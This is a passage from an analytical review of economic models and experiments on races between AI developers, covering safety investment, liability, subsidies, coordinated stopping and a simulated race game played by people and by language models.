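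Developers race faster when safety work is required, because the more they know about safety, the less an extra month of delay reduces the danger. Gan tests this by making safety research 25 percent more productive. If developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise their capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk ends up at 66 percent. In this and similar cases, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. If every developer's safety share rose to 25 percent, the risk would be 53.6 percent with racing and 4.1 percent with a common rule on speed.

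Gan concludes from the model that the White House accord, which does not limit speed, will not slow the race even if Congress turns it into law, though it can lower risk by increasing safety work. This follows almost directly from the assumption that speed depends only on how much computing power goes to capability research. The model omits events such as an audit that holds back a dangerous system for several months, which would also slow development.

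Full publication slows the race as much as a common rule does. If every developer publishes each capability finding at once, nobody can get ahead. Extra research by one developer also makes everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own, so it has to take all of the added risk into account. Leakage also weakened firms' reason to do research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's duopoly when they acted separately, but that research was harmless, so doing less of it meant lost progress.

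Real publication would fall well short of this. Delaying release by a few months would restore part of the head start, developers could keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. The model leaves out this last problem, which matters most for a country that hopes to slow its own industry without helping competitors abroad.

### How much the scenario depends on its inputs

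Several of the most striking numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumed that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to make the model produce that figure. The scenario therefore shows how strong the contest incentive has to be if developers behave that way, but it isn't evidence that a race is that fast.

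Small changes to that incentive have large effects. If a head start counts half as much, developers use only 8 percent of their computing power for capability research, take more than 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. If it counts twice as much, they use 95 percent for capability research. One of the most important unknowns is therefore whether the first company to reach the most powerful AI would keep its customers, which can't be determined from the model.

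Gan also tried a starting risk of 25 percent and adjusted the other inputs to fit. A common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Coordination still lowers the risk, but a government weighing this smaller benefit against years of lost medical or economic progress might well decide differently.

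How much of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if developers first start counting all the danger that their own research adds, the risk drops to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest and developers' neglect of that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither has a fixed share. Gan's average over both orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest, or 44 percent with the lower starting risk. A policy that weakened either force would close much of the gap.

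In Gan's model, even a common rule would not slow development if safety research made no progress during the extra time. If progress is so fast that the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, Gan finds no value of κ at which developers choose the assumed 50 percent. With κ at its original value, they race at the maximum of 95 percent.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a constant limit on research computing is the best form of restraint, because most of the extra time would come while systems are still relatively weak. An extra month is more useful near the end, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety research. The Project prefers a limit on risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk, though it admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors. A well-timed slowdown might therefore require less delay than the 69 months in the table,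 but the developers in Gan's model have to choose one research share for the whole period.

The biggest gap in Gan's model is that safety effort is fixed. If the developers could choose their safety spending, they would move all the computing they use to serve customers into safety, since customers bring them no income. The model therefore reveals a lot about speed but almost nothing about whether competition reduces safety investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players such as the United States and China, also assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, whatever the players spend.

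### Customers, liability and the timing of releases

Competition can raise spending on safety when firms lose customers because of failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competing agencies invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

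The size of the effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. Suppose the agencies' products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the data used for safety training halves the cost of accidents. Each of two competing agencies then aims for about 15 percent more safety training than if the two coordinated, and each of five aims for about 53 percent more than if the five coordinated. But having more competitors also reduces profits, so each of the five competing agencies aims for about 17 percent less than each of the two. In this example, competition therefore increases the safety training each agency aims for compared with a cartel of the same size, but reduces it compared with a less crowded market.

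The supplier of the AI model has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety work helps all its customers, but it has to bargain with each of them over fees and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. Frontier developers are more like this supplier than like the travel agencies. Tsoy's analysis also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. It gives good reason to expect competition to make chatbots more reliable, but little reason to expect competition to reduce dangers that customers can't see.

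A subsidy for the supplier's safety work could correct part of the shortfall, and Tsoy suggests paying for it partly through higher taxes on the firms that benefit. Rules that apply only to the firms using the model are less dependable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak standard for these firms can make the final product less safe, because the supplier does less when it knows they must meet the standard anyway. Suitable standards for both the supplier and its customers can improve safety and leave both better off. Tsoy, who uses different cost assumptions and includes competition among the customers, doesn't find that minimum standards backfire, so this danger may depend on the details of the market.

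Liability could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, but it doesn't by itself end a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release an AI system that may be unsafe. It finds that a single firm chooses the right moment if its liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of profit. If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, the firm should pay a fifth of the harm because it receives a fifth of the benefit, and full liability would make it too cautious.

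Two firms may still release too early under this rule. Suppose each has a system with a 30 percent chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe system earns 1 if its owner has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its owner 3 before it is withdrawn. Testing during the first period would reveal any fault, so a firm learns nothing extra from an immediate release, which loses 0.2 on average. If the firms maximised their joint profit, both would wait. But suppose a firm that releases a safe system alone in the first period keeps 90 percent of the market, instead of half, when its rival arrives.

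That advantage has value only if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no rival to hold off. If the two systems rest on the same technology and are either both safe or both unsafe, they are both safe 70 percent of the time. The advantage is then worth 0.28, more than the loss of 0.2, so both firms release early. If their faults are independent, both systems are safe only 49 percent of the time. The advantage is then worth just under 0.2, so a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it does the same, because waiting would leave it with a tenth of the market and the two firms would share the first-period loss if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". In their model, more similar systems make races more likely, which is worrying because many AI products build on a few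 underlying models.

Competition can also make firms release too late. When tests are poor and the systems are similar, the best way to learn about a danger is to watch a rival's product. Each firm then prefers to let the other go first, and there may be fewer early releases than would maximise their joint profit. Coordination would speed up release in that case. The argument depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that an unsafe system can be withdrawn before it does lasting damage, so it applies much better to ordinary faults than to a loss of control.

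### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also influence a race through the price of chips. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by θ percent. A 1 percent increase in the computing power used for safety raises safety by α percent, and the same increase for performance raises performance by β percent. If a developer doubles both, its safety changes by a factor of

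2^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, this is about 0.84, so a developer that expands without changing its priorities becomes less safe. With θ at 0.5, it is about 1.19, so the developer becomes safer. Among identical developers, more expensive computing power therefore raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more resources can help or harm, but in their model the effect depended on the number of firms, whereas here it depends on how hard it is to keep powerful systems safe.

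Subsidising one developer's computing power can increase the danger if the subsidy is modest and safety is hard to maintain, because the developer uses the subsidy mostly to improve performance. With a large enough subsidy, the other developers can hardly compete, so the favoured one can spend its cheap computing power on safety, and the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent.

When the tradeoff between safety and capability is fairly strong, subsidising the more productive developer tends to be better than helping the weaker one catch up, because a wider gap relieves some of the pressure on the leader. When the tradeoff is very strong, giving no subsidy is best. Supporting a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals often helps, but supporting one that is only somewhat more careful can backfire. These patterns come from computer calculations at many chosen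 parameter values, not mathematical proofs, so the calculations could have missed exceptions.

Of these models' results, the one for very large subsidies comes closest to supporting a single dominant project. It holds only if the project would suffer from a disaster and values performance solely as a way to win. A government that wanted powerful AI soon for its own sake, or that feared a foreign rival it couldn't price out of the market, might use the cheap computing power to go faster.

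## Models of when rivals can agree to stop or slow down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would not help unless the rest of the world agreed to at least minimum standards. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that in a separate session he suggested a slightly slower pace, and that Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too.

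Amodei said it was difficult to slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology and a deal with them would be very hard to enforce. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says that if America stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. The model assumes that developers fix their research shares in advance, but real developers can watch each other and change course. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have built two models of rivals who can do that.

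### How far two rivals go before stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which steadily improves its technology until it stops for good. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

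A firm deciding whether to continue compares two rates. If progress is raising its profit by 30 percent a year and the disaster rate is 20 percent a year, it continues, because it expects to gain more of its future income than it expects to lose. In symbols, it continues while

π′ / π > λ,

where π is its profit, π′ is how fast its own progress raises that profit, and λ is the disaster rate. Harm to anyone else doesn't enter the calculation.

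One of the paper's examples shows how much risk this rule allows. Taking one unit of time as a year, the disaster rate starts at 20 percent a year and doubles about every 21 months. Progress raises the profit of two level firms by 80 percent a year, of which 30 comes from a more valuable product and 50 from taking market share. The formulas then give these stopping points:

| Who decides | Years until stopping | Chance of disaster |
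|---|---|---|
| Both firms, for their joint profit | 1.0 | 22% |
| A firm whose rival never leaves the starting point | 1.9 | 44% |
| A firm that wrongly assumes its level rival has frozen | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh call the firm in the second row a monopolist. It accepts a 44 percent risk even though it has no serious rival, so removing competition would not eliminate the risk. They prove that the race always ends between the second and third rows. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

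The upper limit comes from reasoning backwards. Suppose both firms reach 3.5 years and one stops. The other then faces a rival that is no longer advancing, which means further progress is no longer worth the risk, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. Continuing to race would be worse, because the rival's progress would reduce gains that are already too small. The argument extends to more firms because the last one still racing would stop, so the last two would stop, and so on.

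The same reasoning shows why the firms can't just stop at the point that is best for both. If they planned to stop together after one year, either could gain by continuing a little longer, since the other would already have stopped for good. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium for this example (a set of plans that no firm can improve by changing only its own) in which both firms continue for 3.5 years. Observing each other limits how long the firms race, but only an enforceable agreement would get them to the outcome in the first row.

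The model makes the strong assumption that firms stop permanently, though a developer that pauses can usually restart its training runs. If firms can resume, the upper limit no longer holds, and the threat of resuming could support either a longer race or an earlier stop. The model also assumes that existing systems are safe once development ends. If the danger remains at the level the firms have reached, they care about how fast it is growing, and raising it by the same amount at every stage prolongs the race. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms with a bleak future have less to protect.

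### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The backward argument works only if a firm sees immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms learn this only after a random delay. In that case, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, not yet knowing, keeps advancing and prolongs the danger.

In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent. The chance of disaster within the first year is 63 percent, high enough that both firms would be better off stopping immediately. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay in news exceeds 15 years, and even then stopping together remains possible. With shorter delays, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they may wait each other out for a while. The shorter the delay, the shorter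 this wait can be. Slow news is therefore a modest obstacle to stopping in this example, provided each rival is sure that the other is rational.

Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though a government that wanted a strategic lead at any price would behave in the same way. A rational firm that stops beside such a rival loses ground and gets no safety in return. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

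| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race forever |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Can stop at once, and the more they trust each other, the less likely they are to race forever |

At 50 percent trust that a rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The required trust is low because the danger is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. If that chance were 45 percent, the firms would need about 38 percent trust before they could stop at all. Rivals who disagree about how dangerous the technology is, or who think it only mildly dangerous, would need far more trust.

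As monitoring improves, it can at first make it harder for rival firms to stop, and only later make it easier. Firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, in which case each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Fast news strengthens that temptation because checking takes little time. Or one firm can stop first and hope that the other sees it and follows. Fast news helps here because the first firm spends less time stopped while its rival continues.

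Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, checking before stopping is too attractive, stopping first is still too risky, and the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk. Inspections between deeply suspicious rivals may therefore need to be very fast to help at all, while rivals with more trust benefit from faster news without passing through that middle range.

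Here the firms watch for a decision to stop, whereas Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied developers learning how capable their rivals are. An agreement might well require only monitoring for a stop, such as checking that a data centre has halted its training runs without assessing how good the resulting model is.

### Keeping pace with safety

Most proposals for slowing down don't involve a permanent stop. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing capability gains so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge rises at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading system's capability is above the level of safety knowledge, and the danger persists even during a pause, until safety catches up.

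In an invented example, a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profit by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading system is above the safety level. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra 5 percent a year, half the difference between 30 and 20. A firm that slows down alone gives up 15 percent a year, because its rival's progress still lowers its profit as much as before.

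| Disaster rate when ahead of safety | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 15% a year | Either both race or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 15% a year | Both keep pace, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

The two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's. The middle zone exists because a firm that speeds up ignores the loss it causes its rival. Inside this zone both firms prefer keeping pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, if a leader waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then races on, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

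The firms can keep to a slower pace in the middle zone by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. Under some further conditions, this threat works whenever both firms earn more by keeping to the slower pace than by racing. A firm that is behind may still race to catch up while the leader waits. But if safety is too far behind the leading system, waiting costs too much and the firms keep racing, so this kind of cooperation has to start early.

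When the danger is below 5 percent, the firms have no coordination problem because both want to race. Others who would suffer from a disaster might disagree, but the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that cooperation would be easier if firms also bore society's losses. Helping the firms reach an agreement would achieve nothing in this range, so a government would have to impose a limit or make them liable.

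Faster safety research makes keeping pace easier. If safety in the example advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 1 and 3 percent. But this assumes that the full danger appears as soon as a system passes the safety level. The danger may instead grow gradually as the system moves further past that level. A racing firm pulls ahead of fast-moving safety research only slowly, so in that case both the danger and the gain from racing shrink. If the danger grows slowly enough with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

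Hidden progress makes a promise to keep pace harder to trust. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead before its rival reacts. In their example, firms discount the future at 20 percent a year. They can sustain cooperation with lags of up to about four years if the disaster rate is 10 percent, but only up to about eight months if it is 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag. More transparency never hurts in this model, but the model assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational, which rules out the problem that faster news caused between suspicious rivals.

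### Penalties, retaliation and paid sharing

Fudenberg and Koh's firms reason many steps ahead, which real decision-makers may not do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less foresight. In its evolutionary model, simulated developers compete in pairs, and those that do badly tend to copy those that do well. A developer can always take precautions, never take them, or start with precautions and then copy its opponent's previous move. Skipping precautions saves money and increases speed, but it risks a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned. An inspector may also catch a careless developer, which then loses its income for that round.

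In a short race, developers' payoffs depend almost entirely on winning. If careless developers are s times as fast as careful ones, two careless developers finish sooner but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback. Both do better by being careful when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour spreads through the population only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, developers end up careless although all would be better off careful, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 33 percent, they consider carelessness the better outcome, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so including harm to the public could easily change that conclusion.

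Neither the inspector nor the copying strategy changes these thresholds in a short race. In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per round and a round's ordinary income only 4, so a careless developer that is caught loses little compared with the prize. Retaliation fails for a similar reason, since the careless developer wins before its opponent's response can do it much harm. To be effective, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk.

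In a race of a million rounds, ordinary income matters far more than the prize, and both mechanisms start to work. When inspections are poor, developers that copy their opponents hold out against careless ones over a wider range of risks than always-careful developers do, but the always-careful ones do better when inspections are good. If setbacks are unlikely, strict inspection can make developers more cautious than is good for them. If AI companies expect a decisive lead within a few years, the short race is closer to their situation, and modest fines would do little.

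*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. This makes careless behaviour much rarer, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. However, the simulations use 100 to about 1,000 developers, so the results may apply better to the many companies building AI products than to the handful at the frontier.

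Penalties also need an authority that can impose them, which is hard to find across borders. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. An intermediary matches developers that could gain from sharing chips, data or research findings, and charges them a fee. Sharing speeds up the race, so the fee should equal the expected damage this adds. The intermediary spends the fee on safety research.

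Suppose sharing would bring two developers a combined gain of 20, arranging the deal themselves would cost 15, and the intermediary charges 6. Each developer gains 7 by using the intermediary and only 2.5 by dealing directly. Once they know each other, they could bypass the intermediary and save 3 each. If the intermediary then excluded them from all future deals, each would lose 7 every time, so bypassing it would leave them worse off as long as they expect more deals and are likely to be caught.

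However, the fee has to cover the expected damage and be smaller than the gain from sharing. If the deal in the example raised the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and the catastrophe would do 10,000 in damage, the fee would have to be 100, which nobody would pay. Kapelko assumes that the gains comfortably exceed the fee, but this is least likely for the disasters that the scheme is meant to prevent. A lower fee would attract customers but would subsidise a faster race.

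The scheme also depends on funding safety research that doesn't make AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work also advances capabilities, safety can't win the race, however many more deals are made. In a stricter version of the calculation, if the funded work advances capabilities at all, more deals eventually make matters worse. Kapelko proposes that the intermediary fund only projects whose measured overlap with capabilities is low, but concedes that researchers have no agreed test for some important kinds of safety work, such as studying how models work internally.

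## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Models of races and agreements rest on assumptions about how rivals react to each other. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying people to compete under known rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the evolutionary race model of Han and colleagues into a two-player online game.

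### Two people in a race

Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed with one stranger. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points. Each company earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had moved further by the end won 100 points, worth £2.

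The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the points from each round. If both players stick to one choice throughout, the formulas in the paper give these expected earnings:

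| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, choosing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, both players are far better off if both choose Safe. But a player can still gain from an occasional Unsafe move. One in nine rounds beats a rival who always chooses Safe, and at a maximum of 60 percent it carries a risk of only about 7 percent.

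Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

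The figure was 64 percent in the group with a maximum of 10 percent. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum of 60 percent. The difference is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

In an exploratory analysis, people responded to what their rival had just done. Suppose a player has just chosen Safe and would have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had also chosen Safe. In the full regression, that chance rises to about 65 percent if the rival chose Unsafe instead. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of carelessness, it rises only to about 57 percent, and the effect just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

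The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raises the chance of an Unsafe move from 50 to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant, and not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The idea that falling behind encourages risk has some support from tournament experiments, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win.

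These patterns may not be cause and effect. Suppose Ann is careless by nature and Ben copies her. Ann will then tend to make more Unsafe moves right after Ben's, and a regression may make her carelessness look like a reaction to his.

The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival. They might have chosen Unsafe just as often if each pair had shared the prize. It doesn't show how people handle a shared danger either, because staying behind protects a player in this game, whereas in an AI race the leader's disaster would also hurt trailing companies and the public. Sharing the danger might make players more careful, because their mistakes would hurt others, or less careful, because, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue, a firm that can't escape the danger may as well try to win.

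### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' choices in the first five rounds with those people had made.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Difference from people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | −39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | −34 |
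| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | −23 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | −2 |
| People | 56% | |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | +17 to +27 |

GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average as people but plays differently. In a statistical model that predicts Unsafe choices, the rival's previous move is by far the best predictor for people, with 48 percent of the weight, but it has only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also vary much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

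The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time regardless of the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. People barely reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 percent risk, which also conflicts with theory. At its main settings, the evolutionary model of the game predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the evolutionary model to their data only by assuming much more random behaviour.

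Instructions had a larger effect on the models than most features of the game. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Compared with the most cautious description, the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

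It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. Five of the seven players were small or fast versions of their makers' models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

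Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as rivals were added, but each figure comes from only 30 races, and larger groups also had different payoffs per round. The results therefore do little to show whether more developers make a race more dangerous, as several of the theoretical models predict.

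### Competition and moral conduct

Other experiments do compare people who compete with people who don't, though not in AI races. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues recruited 45 research teams, each of which designed an online experiment on whether competition changes moral behaviour. Huber and colleagues then ran all 45 experiments, randomly assigning each of 18,123 participants to one experiment, in either its competition or its control group.

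In one design, people solved puzzles and earned £0.10 for each one they reported solving, so they could gain by lying. Members of the competition group earned another £0.70 if they reported solving more than a rival did. In another, the competition and control groups did the same dull computer task, but only the competition group could win a prize, £10 for the best of 25 players. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

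On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52 percent of the time. Huber and colleagues found no clear average effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

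The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation across designs of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition makes behaviour worse in about 70 percent of designs and better in the rest. Huber and colleagues calculate that one more experiment of similar size could plausibly produce anything from a harm of 0.48 standard deviations to an improvement of 0.31. A result from a single game, including the AI race game, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

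The small average effect doesn't contradict the race models, which assume that a careful company can lose a very large prize to a careless one, not that rivalry makes people less moral. In 26 of the 45 designs, bad behaviour improved a participant's chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, but they had too few designs to rule one out, and the prizes were small.

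Competition may also do less harm when customers favour less harmful products. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm uninvolved people, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and buyers kept choosing the less harmful product even though it cost more, and this behaviour generally persisted when features of the market changed. A responsible firm in such a market can survive by selling to buyers who prefer its product, but a careful AI developer may not have that option if one company wins most of the market or if customers can't tell which system is safer.

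Discussion may strengthen this kind of restraint. According to idw, a German science news service, a follow-up experiment published in 2024 by Bartling and three colleagues showed that public discussion can promote socially responsible behaviour in markets. The experiment did not examine differences in nationality or income, which might make agreement harder. Competing AI developers in different countries would face at least the obstacle of nationality.

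### Comparing a race, a common rule and a merged team

None of these experiments compares the arrangements that AI developers might choose between. A new experiment could randomly assign groups of three people to a race, a race with a common rule, or a merged team. Each person would have a budget to spend on speed or safety, and all groups would have the same total budget and the same chances of disaster. In the race, one person would win the prize. Under the common rule, the prize would be the same, but nobody could spend more than a fixed amount on speed. The merged team would pool its budget, decide together and share the prize.

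Merging both removes the contest for the prize and replaces individual decisions with group ones. Adding groups whose members decide separately but split the prize equally would show which change matters. Researchers could also compare a limit they impose with one that players agree on and have to monitor themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns as subjects for future experiments.

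To find out whether players under a speed limit spend the spare money on safety or keep it, researchers would need to give them separate budgets for speed and safety. In the existing game, people who choose Unsafe 56 percent of the time advance an average of 1.28 steps per round. Requiring them to choose Safe would cut this to 1 step and remove all the risk, but researchers can work that out from the rules without running an experiment.

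A disaster should also wipe out the earnings of everyone in the group, so that players share the danger, and harm someone outside the group, for example by cancelling a donation to charity, so that they have a public to protect. To study different kinds of failure, researchers could hide faults in some projects and record whether a merged team overlooks faults that separate rivals would find. Adding a competitor outside the group would show whether a common rule or merger survives foreign competition.

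Such an experiment would need many participants because members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as only one observation. Huber and colleagues found an average effect of 0.085 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two arrangements, an experiment would need about 2,200 groups per arrangement, or nearly 20,000 people across three arrangements. With a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the three arrangements would require only about 1,600 people in total.

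Several teams would need to design different versions of the game and combine their results, because recruiting more participants would not solve the problem of relying on one game. Language models could help find flaws in the rules cheaply before people play, provided researchers first check that the models understand the game. Even a well-designed experiment would involve volunteers playing for a few pounds. Strategy exercises with officials and experts are closer to the real decisions, but give researchers less control over what they compare.

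## Innovation in planned economies

Soviet planners expected coordination to speed up innovation, because a single authority could end duplicated research, pass every discovery to every factory and fund the most promising technologies. In *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, Schroeder (1989) reports that the results fell short, using output per worker as a rough gauge of technology. In the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe together, output per worker fell from about 56 percent of the level in the main Western economies in 1960 to about half in 1987.

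The Soviet Union spent heavily on research for a country at its level of development, so too little research spending does not explain why its technology lagged behind the West's. But planned economies were also poorer than the West, largely cut off from its trade, and repressive, and any of these could have held technology back. How particular planning rules affected particular decisions is therefore better evidence about coordination than the overall gap in technology.

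### How a plan introduced a new product

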